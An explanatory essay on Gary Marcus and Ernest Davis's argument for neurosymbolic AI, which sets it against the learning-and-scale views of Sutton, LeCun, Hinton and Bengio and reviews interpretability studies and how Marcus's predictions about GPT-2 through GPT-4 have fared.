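# Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's case for neurosymbolic AI

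## What Marcus and Davis propose

Neurosymbolic AI systems combine a neural network with symbol manipulation, which means computing by rules stated over variables. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis are among the best-known advocates of this approach. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of two AI companies. Davis is a computer scientist at the same university who specialises in commonsense reasoning. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Marcus and Davis argued that nobody should trust AI until it has common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, time, space, causes and people that most people share and seldom state. Five months later, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus turned the argument into a four-step research programme.

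A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and passes on a result. The weights start out random. Over many examples, a procedure called backpropagation compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning uses networks with several layers of units. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason.

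GPT-2, the LLM Marcus focused on most, had only the first kind of training. OpenAI released it in 2019, too late for the book to discuss. It could continue a sentence fragment in fluent, plausible prose, but it often lost track of the facts in what it wrote. Google's chatbot Meena, which had almost ten times as much training text, appeared while Marcus was editing his paper. In an interview, InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis listed speech transcription, machine translation and photo tagging as important successes of AI, and superhuman play at chess and Go as astonishing but frivolous ones. They said AI could not read a book or watch a film and understand what was going on. Deep learning worked when it had immense amounts of data and new cases resembled the old ones, so a self-driving car trained in one city might do badly in another.

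Marcus's goal is what he calls robust AI, a system that applies what it knows systematically and reliably to a wide range of problems and carries what it learns from one setting to another, as an ordinary adult does. It need not be superhuman. He contrasts it with narrow systems, which do one thing extremely well, and with what he calls "pointillistic" ones, which get many cases right but fail unpredictably on similar ones. His example is an image classifier that recognises school buses but fails when one is lying on its side in the snow. He and Davis think robustness requires "deep understanding", the ability to look at any scenario and answer a journalist's questions about it: who, what, where, why, when and how.

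### A network that cannot copy a 1

Marcus's argument for symbols starts from a toy problem. A multilayer perceptron, the textbook kind of deep network, is trained on a few binary numbers (0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100) to return each one unchanged. A person sees the rule at once. The network also appears to have learned it, since it copies new numbers such as 1110 and 1100 correctly. But it fails on numbers ending in 1. These lie outside the training distribution, the range of cases that resemble those the network learned from, because all the training numbers end in 0.

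| Test input | A person's answer | The network's typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network has one output unit for each digit, each with its own weights. Throughout training the right answer for the last digit was 0, so the last unit learned to output 0 for any input. The other three units learned to copy, but nothing in the design applies what they learned to the fourth. The last input unit has a similar problem. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the signal that travels over it, and this unit only ever sent 0, so its weights stayed at their random starting values. Marcus reports that adding layers or making them bigger makes no difference.

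The rule f(x) = x, by contrast, doesn't depend on particular digits or positions. It returns 1111 when x is 1111, and 10101 when x is 10101, a number whose length did not appear in the network's training data. It works for odd numbers even if none has been tried before.

The comparison is a little unfair to the network. A programmer supplied the rule, while the network had to infer one from four examples, which fit "copy the first three digits and write 0" as well as "copy everything". The network's answer is consistent with the examples, but it reflects a different generalisation from the one people make. Marcus's complaint is that people need machines to generalise the way people do.

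Marcus also cautions that success depends heavily on how the designer sets up the problem, above all on the architecture and on how the inputs are encoded. If the network takes each number as a single quantity, on one input unit joined to one output unit that simply passes on its weighted input, it only has to learn a weight of 1 to copy odd numbers correctly. A design that applies the same weights at every digit position would also work. Marcus grants that many fixes exist for this puzzle and says he uses it only to illustrate a wider difficulty. One arithmetic learner he cites could add as many as six 1s but failed at seven.

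### Variables, and whether infants use them

Four ideas from school algebra make the rule work. A variable, such as x, is a placeholder. An instance is a particular value, such as 3. A binding ties the variable to the instance, so that for now x is 3. An operation, such as addition or comparison, acts on the variable's current value. So y = x + 2 applies to every number, including those nobody has tried. Ordinary software is built almost entirely from these ideas. A microprocessor can shift a row of bits one place to the left without any training, because its designers defined the operation for every bit. A program can use the same tools to build tree structures, such as folders inside folders, and to keep a record of an individual whose properties change.

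Marcus thinks human minds contain something of this kind, and his most striking evidence is an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 1999. They played 7-month-old infants two minutes of syllable triplets that followed one pattern, either ABB ("ga ti ti") or ABA ("ga ti ga"). Then they played triplets made of new syllables. Some kept the pattern, as "wo fe fe" does for an infant used to ABB, and some broke it. In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the triplets that broke the pattern, by 40% on average. A second experiment changed the syllables to rule out a phonetic clue. A third compared AAB with ABB, so that infants could not tell the patterns apart just by noticing a doubled syllable. Both produced similar results. Memory for particular sounds could not explain these results, since the test syllables were new. The infants seemed to have learned a relation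 between A and B that any syllable could fill.

Larger studies have not replicated the finding. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment with 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, using the original recordings and procedure, and found no difference in looking time. In September 2026 the ManyBabies consortium, which runs infant experiments across many laboratories, reported its own attempt in *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026). It tested 839 infants between 5 and 12 months old in 30 laboratories and analysed the data of 650. Infants looked equally long whether or not a triplet kept the pattern. The data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The team had planned a sample large enough to probably detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation,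 and the 1999 effects were around eight to twelve times that size.

The consortium did not replicate the 1999 study exactly. It recorded new syllables that would suit many languages, and only 19 of its infants matched the 1999 group in age, language and procedure. But the Dutch study used the original recordings and also found no effect. A more serious objection, which McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) raise in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, is that nobody quite knows whether a longer look means surprise, interest, confusion or something else. Offshoots of the project are still testing rule learning with pupil size and brain measurements. So the null result does not prove that infants lack the ability, but the 1999 study is now weak evidence that they have it. Even if the 1999 result had held up, it would not have settled the matter, because, as Visser and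 colleagues note, other researchers soon built neural networks that reproduced the infants' behaviour.

This removes the neatest evidence for the claim about human minds, though Marcus has other evidence, such as that adults extend the patterns of their language to foreign sounds and that people can learn logic and write programs. The engineering claim is mostly unaffected. Marcus remarks that brains have no chips for decimal arithmetic, yet nobody thinks computers should do without them.

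### Hybrid architecture

Marcus and Davis ended their book with a recipe that starts with the core frameworks of human knowledge, which they list as time, space, causality, physical objects and people. Developers would put these in an architecture that can take in any other kind of knowledge, add powerful reasoning, connect it all to perception, movement and language, and use it to build models of the world. The final step, which they call the "keystone", is a system that learns as a child does, from every source it can find and with the help of everything it already knows. The 2020 paper rearranges the recipe into four steps and introduces learning at the start.

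Marcus wants to combine symbol manipulation and neural networks in one system, called neurosymbolic or hybrid, because each has a weakness. Variables and operations explain how a rule applies to new cases but not where the rule comes from, so somebody has to write it. Neural networks learn from data on a huge scale but generalise unreliably. The idea goes back to his work in the early 1990s, when he and the psychologist Steven Pinker proposed that children form the English past tense with a rule (add "-ed") for regular verbs and a memory resembling a neural network for exceptions such as "sang".

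By 2020 Marcus could also point to hybrids in everyday use. Google Search combined neural networks with a symbolic database of facts. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searched a tree of possible moves and used networks to judge the positions it reached. The networks played worse without the search. Marcus would also accept a successor to deep learning as the learning half of a hybrid, if it needed less data and energy.

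### Knowledge, and the way out of a tea kettle

The next step is to give the hybrid a great deal of knowledge, since it would be useless with nothing to reason about. Marcus wants much of this knowledge to be abstract and causal. For example, if you break a bottle of liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape. This rule holds for bottles of any size, shape or colour, including kinds nobody has yet made. It allows for exceptions, and it can be used to reason about what would have happened had the bottle stayed whole. Such facts are hard to collect from text because writers seldom state what every reader knows.

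The system would still learn most of its knowledge, since no designer can anticipate every new gadget. But Marcus wants learning to start from built-in frameworks for time, space and causality. He argues that a learner that already knows what kinds of thing exist has fewer hypotheses to search. He cites convolution, a design that looks for the same visual feature everywhere in an image, as an example of innate knowledge already used in deep learning, and asks why designers should not build in more. In 1989, Yann LeCun showed that a network with convolution read handwritten digits more accurately than a simpler network without it.

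A 2017 paper by Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue, *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, shows in detail what such knowledge might look like. They wrote 72 axioms and 78 definitions in formal logic, covering time, space, objects, containers and the actions of someone handling them. They want general principles like these, none of which mentions tea kettles, to explain why the water in a kettle with its lid on can only come out of the spout.

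The argument starts with an imaginary cork in the spout. The kettle, lid and cork together completely surround the space that holds the water, so they form a closed container. Matter moves continuously, so water cannot get out without crossing the boundary somewhere. It cannot cross through the kettle wall or the lid, because two objects cannot overlap. It can cross through the cork, which is only a region of space with nothing in it to stop the water. Any water that gets out must therefore leave through the spout.

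To state this formally, the authors need a concept they call a history, a function that assigns a region of space to each moment. The imaginary cork is a history. It is not an object, but it moves with the kettle when somebody picks the kettle up. Stated in terms of histories, the same principle explains why a toy in a sealed box stays there while someone carries the box. The reasoning doesn't depend on the kettle's shape or material, so it should extend to a model with an oddly placed spout, if the machine's perception can find the hole.

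Davis and colleagues contrast this with physical simulation, the usual way for a computer to predict how things move. To predict what happens when someone shakes a closed can half full of sand, a simulator needs the position and shape of every grain and must trace every collision. The axioms show in a few lines that the sand stays in the can, which is the useful answer, and it holds whatever else is true about the sand. The axioms also support several kinds of inference. If an object inside a rigid closed box must stay there, then an object outside it now was not inside it earlier, and if something did get out, the box was not rigid.

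All this is elegant, but the demonstration behind it is slight. The authors checked five inferences with a theorem prover, a program that works through proofs in formal logic, and the kettle was not one of them. Their objects are solid and indestructible, and the theory can handle liquids only by treating every drop as a separate object. Proving that someone can put a small object into an open container took 300 steps. They call the analysis "complex, highly incomplete, unimplemented, and untested". It took about three person-months, and they guess that a theory of 200,000 axioms would need 250 person-years if effort grew in proportion, though they admit this is not a safe assumption. (At 150 axioms and definitions per three months, the figure is nearer 330.) Nobody knows how much of common sense 200,000 axioms would cover. Five years later, in *Physical Reasoning in an Open World*, Zeng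 and Davis (2022) implemented a program that reasons about containers from very incomplete information, for what they call a "toy microworld".

### Reasoning and cognitive models in Romeo and Juliet

The third step is to reason with knowledge. Someone who knows that all humans are mortal can infer that Plato and Aristotle were mortal without memorising each case. Marcus's larger example is Cyc, a project Doug Lenat launched in 1984 to write common sense down in logical form, which has taken thousands of person-years. Marcus says that most people in AI who have heard of Cyc consider it a failure, and that its commercial uses look modest. But he thinks that, at its best, it reasons in a way that no neural network of 2020 could approach.

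The demonstration uses *Romeo and Juliet*. Cyc holds a synopsis of the play as a series of time points, each with a list of statements that are true at that moment, including what the characters know, intend and expect. It also has general knowledge about poison, death and marriage, such as the rule that a dead person does not have to marry anyone. An essay on Shakespeare would probably not mention this rule, but the plot depends on it, because Juliet takes a potion that makes her seem dead to escape marrying Paris. A reasoner with this rule and a record of who believes what and when can work out why she would want her family to think she had died. Marcus suggests that the rule might follow from a broader one, that obligations bind only the living. A person can also inspect each step of the reasoning, which is much harder to do with a neural network's weights.

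The list of time points is an example of a cognitive model, the subject of the fourth step. A cognitive model (or world model) is an internal record of things, their properties and their relations, updated as events unfold. Someone who hears that an empty shelf has received two books, then one more, will picture a shelf of three books. Marcus gives a richer example, in which a child is alone in a room at noon with a cookie in a closed jar. At 12:05 the jar is closed and there is no cookie. Anyone can infer that the child opened the jar, took the cookie, ate it and closed the jar. They can also work out that the child took the cookie before eating it and before closing the jar, but not whether the eating or the closing came first. A system needs a record of the jar, the cookie and the child, a rule about containers, and the ability to reason about time to draw these conclusions. Marcus believes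 GPT-2 had none of these, and he attributes its errors to their absence.

Marcus acknowledges that Cyc has limits too. Knowledge engineers translated the play's story into logic by hand, and Cyc reasoned over their translation. It had no vision and little ability to read ordinary language. The example usefully shows that a machine can draw subtle conclusions about love, death and deception once people have interpreted the story for it, but this is still some way short of deep understanding.

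### What is necessary, and what was missing

In his paper, Marcus mainly makes claims about what robust AI requires. His central claim is that AI will never be robust unless it reasons over detailed internal models of the world and has substantial knowledge to draw on. He is more confident about some parts than others. He calls it a "strong bet" that any robust system will bind variables, and he "strongly suspects" that serious progress needs built-in frameworks of knowledge. Much of his argument is that symbol manipulation is the only known machinery that handles abstract knowledge reliably. Any alternative found since he wrote in February 2020 would weaken that argument. He also allows that a network might manipulate symbols internally without its designers intending it, and he would count that as a success for symbol manipulation, which makes his claim harder to refute than it first looks.

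Marcus says a hybrid architecture is "surely not" enough, and that even all four steps together might not be, though he expects them to bring trustworthy AI much closer. He compares saying that the right design combines learning with symbols to saying that a web browser should be written in a general-purpose programming language, which is true but doesn't explain how to build the browser. Robustness alone wouldn't make AI trustworthy either, and Marcus and Davis also ask for good engineering, human values and regulation.

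In 2020 most of the difficult parts of the proposal had not been built. Marcus knew of no system that could learn axioms like those for containers, so people would have to keep writing them. Finding the relevant piece of knowledge at the right moment was another open problem. His example is John Grisham's thriller *The Firm*, in which whether the hero gets caught depends on how fast a photocopier works. A machine might well store the photocopier's speed among millions of other facts and still fail to identify it as relevant to the plot.

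The biggest gap was in turning text into a cognitive model. Cyc could reason over such a model but couldn't derive one from prose, while GPT-2 could take in any amount of prose but, in Marcus's view, built no model at all. Marcus wrote that it would be a major step forward if a program could read a plot summary on Wikipedia and produce by itself the kind of record that Cyc's engineers had made by hand, but very few people were working on this.

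## The case for learning and scale

Marcus's opponents disagree with him about different things. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), objects to building human knowledge into AI, while Geoffrey Hinton objects to using symbols. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton for their work on deep learning, expect networks to learn whatever symbolic reasoning AI needs. Only Sutton's argument is mainly about scaling, which means improving a model by adding data, parameters and computation, with little hand-built knowledge.

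### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem, because computation keeps getting cheaper. During a typical project, the computation available to a researcher looks fixed, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve results. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the hand-built knowledge tends to get in the way because it complicates the program. Adding it has also taken time that could have gone into methods that scale.

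The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go programs succeeded 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers dropped their hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, and to build in only the methods that can discover such things. This is nearly the opposite of Marcus's plan to start from frameworks for time, space and causality.

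Marcus replied that Sutton's examples all come from closed domains. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Interpreting a news story is a different kind of problem, as was working out how to fix an air filter on Apollo 13 before the astronauts ran out of air. In open-ended domains, Marcus wrote, sheer computation always gave results too spotty to rely on. That was a fair description of GPT-2, but it is a weaker reply to Sutton now, because language is about as open-ended as a domain can be and LLMs have improved enormously at it, largely through more data and computation.

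Marcus has a better argument about the games themselves. DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing against itself, as starting from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that its programmers had supplied the rules, the structure of the board, the convolutional layers and the whole procedure for searching a tree of moves. They also gave it a way to exploit the symmetry of a Go board under rotation and reflection, which they left out when a successor, AlphaZero, played chess. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had no built-in rules or tree search, so it came closer to a blank slate. Marcus guessed that it would have failed at Go.

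Sutton and Marcus both count the Go programs as evidence for their side. Sutton sees tree search as a general method for turning computation into better play, while Marcus sees it as symbol manipulation, because the program builds a structure of possible positions and applies rules to it. They can both be right, because Sutton's essay is against hand-coding knowledge, which is a much stronger objection to Cyc and the container axioms than to hybrid architectures.

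### LeCun on what must be innate

LeCun and Marcus debated at New York University on 5 October 2017. According to an announcement from the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, LeCun believed that general learning mechanisms would matter most, while Marcus believed that AI would be limited without much more innate machinery for particular domains. Marcus brought a list of ten candidates, including representations of objects, operations over variables, causality and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. By Marcus's account, the philosopher David Chalmers, who moderated, pressed LeCun on the list, and LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate.

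Marcus replied that one of the ten, translational invariance, is what LeCun's convolution builds in. LeCun's 1989 paper concluded that generalisation improves "as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up". This is a fair point, but it proves less than Marcus needs, because convolution constrains a network's wiring and contains no information about what kinds of thing an image might show. A framework for causality or physical objects would be a much bigger addition. Marcus conceded that his positive case is the weaker half of his argument, since he knew of no systematic search for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many different problems.

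Five years later the gap had narrowed. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that everyone working in deep learning agrees that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. They see the dispute as whether designers have to hard-code this ability or a network can learn it from examples. They favour an account of human evolution in which symbols were invented late, to coordinate joint work, and most thinking doesn't use them.

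Browning and LeCun also raised an engineering objection. Backpropagation needs small adjustments to change the output smoothly, which doesn't happen in a module of discrete, hand-written rules. Forcing all reasoning through such a module would create a bottleneck. They added that researchers had worked on hybrids since the 1980s, and that in many cases the results were not remotely as good as those of neural networks. But LeCun is not a believer in scale, since he and Browning also wrote that nobody can build human-like intelligence just by scaling up.

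Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, called this a "monumental concession". In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had called for operations on large vectors to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols. Marcus argued that a system that learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid, because how it came to do so is a separate matter from whether it does. He wrote that "of course" a network could learn to manipulate symbols, though in 2001 he had thought it unlikely. He doubted that any existing network had. Minerva, a leading model of 2022, had scored 50% on a hard school mathematics exam but still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

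### Hinton and Bengio on symbols

Hinton has been the most hostile to symbols. In a 2015 talk he compared them to the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists once thought light needed to travel through. The physicists had reasoned by analogy from the waves they understood, and Hinton thought that people who put symbolic logic inside an intelligent machine were making the same kind of mistake. Browning and LeCun describe him as representing those who want a system that uses symbols correctly in the world but doesn't need to manipulate them internally. Hinton later likened work on hybrids to persisting with petrol engines in the age of electric cars, and in November 2020 he told *Technology Review* that deep learning would be "able to do everything".

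Marcus complained in 2020 that Hinton had not written anything lengthy in recent years to explain his objection, so Marcus answered objections he had heard from others. One is that symbols are biologically implausible. Marcus replied that nobody knows how neurons play chess at Kasparov's level either, even though Kasparov's brain did so. This answers the objection but gives no positive reason to expect symbols inside a network. Hinton used his analogy to warn against inferring a system's internal mechanism from its behaviour, and the only real way to answer him is to examine that mechanism directly.

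Bengio's position is closer to Marcus's. They debated in Montreal on 23 December 2019, and AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported that they found common ground on hybrid systems but differed over terminology and history. Montreal.AI's *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio* lists five further posts between them by New Year's Day, including Bengio's definition of deep learning and a reply from Marcus on terminology. Bengio wanted to extend deep learning so that networks could extract causal relations from how data shift and discover modular structure for themselves. Marcus liked both ideas but did not expect them to be enough.

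In the written exchange after the debate, Bengio bet that networks could achieve the symbol-like computation that people may perform, "using a substrate very different from GOFAI". GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", refers to programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules. He expected such networks to have human limitations, such as handling only a few levels of recursion (rules applied within rules), but also to learn, cope with uncertainty and avoid the enormous searches that slow down symbolic reasoning.

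### Sutton and Sutskever on LLMs in 2025

In 2025 two prominent defenders of learning criticised LLMs in terms much like Marcus's. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that LLMs mimic people and can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He questioned whether they have world models at all. He also said that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems in the training data but does nothing to favour one that generalises well. When Patel brought up the models' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves.

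But Sutton's remedy is very different from Marcus's. Sutton suspects that LLMs depend too much on human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. That would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He does want a world model, but one that an agent learns by acting and seeing what happens. He said that learning and search had "totally won" the old contest between general methods and symbolic ones.

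Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI and co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. He did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was a coding model that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. He compared models to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than a gifted student who did well after 100. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

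Sutskever did not suggest that the missing thing was symbols. When Patel mentioned how hard it might be for a network to learn to judge a half-finished line of reasoning, Sutskever said this sounded like a "lack of faith in deep learning". He came closest to Marcus when he speculated that evolution had hard-coded the emotions that guide human decisions, which would be innate but not symbolic machinery. Both interviews support Marcus's doubts about scaling LLMs but not his neurosymbolic programme.

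### Marcus's test

In a 2020 paper, Marcus proposed a way to find out whether a network manipulates symbols. Researchers would look for a mapping between the network's parts and the parts of symbol manipulation (variables, bindings and operations), roughly as chemistry maps onto physics. Good performance isn't enough to show this, because very different mechanisms can carry out the same computation. Marcus wrote that if the parts of a successful network map perfectly, both neural networks and symbol manipulation have won, whatever the designers intended, and that if none of them map, symbol manipulation has lost. He didn't say what to conclude if only some of them map.

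The older experiments measured only performance. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, whose work Marcus cites, had shown that networks trained to turn commands into actions could learn "walk twice" and "jump" and still fail on "jump twice". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they overcame this kind of failure in a standard network by changing how they trained it. They used a transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, in which components called attention heads move information between positions in a text. They trained it on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own invented grammar, so memorising word meanings did not help. The network had to work out the meanings from a few examples and combine them in new ways.

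Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a puzzle of the same kind, in which one made-up word might stand for a red circle and another might mean "repeat three times". The people followed the rules in about 81% of their answers and the network in about 82%. The network also made similar mistakes, partly because Lake and Baroni had included typical human errors in its training. But unlike the rule f(x) = x, which works for any input, the network failed completely on other tests when the right output was longer than any in its training, or when sentences had new and more complex structures.

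In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a small transformer, with no parts designed to bind variables, on short programs made of lines such as a = 3, b = a and c = b. They asked it for the value of one variable, which could require following a chain of up to four assignments while ignoring other chains added as distractions. At first the network guessed numbers from the program. Then it learned a shortcut that favoured assignments near the top. Finally it learned to follow the chains, and got more than 99% of new programs right. By altering the activity at particular points in the network and checking how its answers changed, the researchers found that it used its internal activity as a memory with addresses, and that certain attention heads carried values from one line to the next.

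This was a tiny network trained only on assignments. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for something similar in ordinary LLMs. They used the ABA and ABB patterns from Marcus's infant experiment, with arbitrary tokens (the units of text an LLM reads) in place of syllables. They gave the model a few examples of one pattern and had it complete a new example.

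They found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in the early layers turn each token into something like a variable, which records the token's role in the pattern (A or B) and mostly drops its identity. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in the later layers retrieve the token that currently fills that role. When the researchers transplanted activity from one context into another, the answers changed as this account predicts, and disabling the heads made performance worse. After the failed replications, the evidence that LLMs treat A and B as variables is better than the evidence that 7-month-olds do.

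### World models inside networks

Marcus also wants systems to use variables to keep a record of the world, and here the results are less favorable to networks. The best-known positive result is *Emergent World Representations* (2023), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They then trained a second, much smaller network to read the state of the board from the first one's internal activity, and it got more than 98% of squares right. When they edited this internal board, the transformer's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited version, which makes the internal board look very much like a cognitive model.

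Later work found that such models can be shallow. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The best one gave valid directions almost every time. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its answers contained streets that do not exist. When they closed 1% of the real streets, so that the model had to find detours, its accuracy fell to 67%.

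In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then gave it a little extra training to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that has learned Newton's mechanics. Its forces were wrong, and the formula that best described them was nonsensical and changed with the sample of solar systems. They also returned to Othello, where their model often seemed to track which moves were legal next rather than the whole board. These results show that accurate prediction is poor evidence of a world model. Marcus made the same point about GPT-2's fluent prose. The results don't show that the largest LLMs lack world models, because the models tested were small and narrowly trained.

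### Who the evidence favours

The binding experiments support Marcus's claim about what computation is needed. Two quite different networks, trained only to predict the right output, developed parts that act like variables and bindings. This is a problem for Hinton's comparison of symbols to the aether, though Hinton could answer that patterns of graded activity are not symbols in the sense he attacked.

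The same experiments count against the claim that designers must build binding in. In 2022 Marcus took a more cautious position: either symbol manipulation is innate, or something else is innate that makes it possible to learn symbol manipulation. A transformer fits the second possibility. It is not a blank slate, since people designed attention, and unlike the network that couldn't copy a final 1, it applies the same weights at every position in a text. But every learner has some innate starting point, so no experiment could refute a claim that broad. The question in 2017 was whether AI needs innate machinery for particular domains. Attention has nothing in it about objects, space or causes, so LeCun was right about operations over variables, one of the ten items on Marcus's list.

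The test does little to decide between Marcus and Bengio, because a transformer that follows chains of four assignments fits what both expected. Bengio expected symbol-like computation in an unfamiliar substrate, with only a few levels of recursion, and Marcus expected some mechanism for binding variables.

"Maps onto" can be strict or loose. Marcus suggested that a network might have parts that recognisably act as variables and bindings if it stores each experience in a separate memory and can retrieve it and compute over it. A great many networks would meet that standard. He applied a much stricter one to the identity function, where a rule had to hold for every value a variable can take, at any length. Ordinary software meets the stricter standard by design, but experiments on a sample of patterns and short programs cannot show that a trained network does.

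## How the predictions have fared

Marcus, often with Davis, has made several kinds of prediction, and they have fared very differently. He took particular mistakes by LLMs as signs that they lacked something and would continue to lack it. He expected scaling alone to stall. He also listed tasks and bet that AI would not manage them by a given date.

### Mistakes as symptoms

In February 2020 Marcus wrote that AI systems without detailed models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". His evidence included GPT-2's answers to some very easy prompts. In one prompt, a person has dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up. Asked where the clothes were, GPT-2 wrote "at my mom's house". In another, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. Both answers are the right type, a place and a number. Marcus concluded that GPT-2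 had learned which types of word follow which, but kept no record of the clothes or the frogs that it could update.

GPT-3, with roughly 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, appeared that May. OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access, so they ran about 150 prompts through someone else's account. In August, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reported failures in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, in keeping track of objects and people, and in staying on the subject. The most famous example is a prompt about a thirsty person with a cold who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it, then added, "You are now dead." Its answer to the dry-cleaning question was "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world".

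In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave a newer version of GPT-3 the prompts that earlier models had failed. It got between five and seven of nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strictly one marks, and four and a half of six GPT-3 failures. It now correctly placed the clothes at the dry cleaner's. Alexander saw a cycle in which Marcus finds a task that supposedly needs real understanding, a bigger model does it a year or two later, and Marcus finds a harder one.

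Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts that an older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that had got worse. LLMs also choose their words partly at random. If a model answers each question correctly half the time, it will get about half of its failures right on a second try, even if the model hasn't changed. Davis reran the whole set from the 2020 article and found a much smaller improvement, with some old errors fixed and some new ones. Others wondered whether OpenAI had cheated by patching specific answers. In March 2022 *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* described a question about a meaningless correlation with Donald Trump's tweets, which had once produced various nonsensical answers and now produced the same sensible one every time. Alexander had tried a similar problem alongside each of Marcus's and found no sign that OpenAI had patched the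 originals.

GPT-4 made most of this moot. A 2023 forum post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 problems Alexander had used. A model with a 50% chance on each problem would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts, so luck can't explain the result. The answers might have been in GPT-4's training data, since the problems had been online for years, but it did just as well when a commenter reworded a couple of them. Questions at this level are no longer a useful test of leading models.

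Marcus maintains that the examples were never the point. In his reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he conceded that the probability of a right answer had gone up but saw "zero qualitative change", because in his view the models still had no cognitive models. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected the same result. The prediction was a safe one, and a commenter on the post that celebrated GPT-4's perfect score caught the model misidentifying the third word of a sentence. But humans fail too, and the claim that people will still find failures in the models is much weaker than the claim that the models will "forever resemble GPT-2".

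Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, made this point with a five-year-old, who scored 73% on Marcus's questions against GPT-3's 63%. Nobody thinks the child is missing a part of the brain that adults have. Alexander argued that enough pattern-matching becomes world-modelling, in children and perhaps in networks, though he was about 50% confident in this. Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about their abilities. He still thought GPT-3 was built for the wrong goal, extending text instead of expressing intentions. He believed this was why nobody used it to answer email or write a legal brief, though people now use LLMs for both.

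Davis and Marcus had already seen AI do well on one test of common sense, the Winograd schema, in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed such pairs as a test of understanding in 2010, and Davis wrote most of the standard collection. At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. By November 2019, a system based on a language model had reached 90%, close to the 92% that people scored on a similar set.

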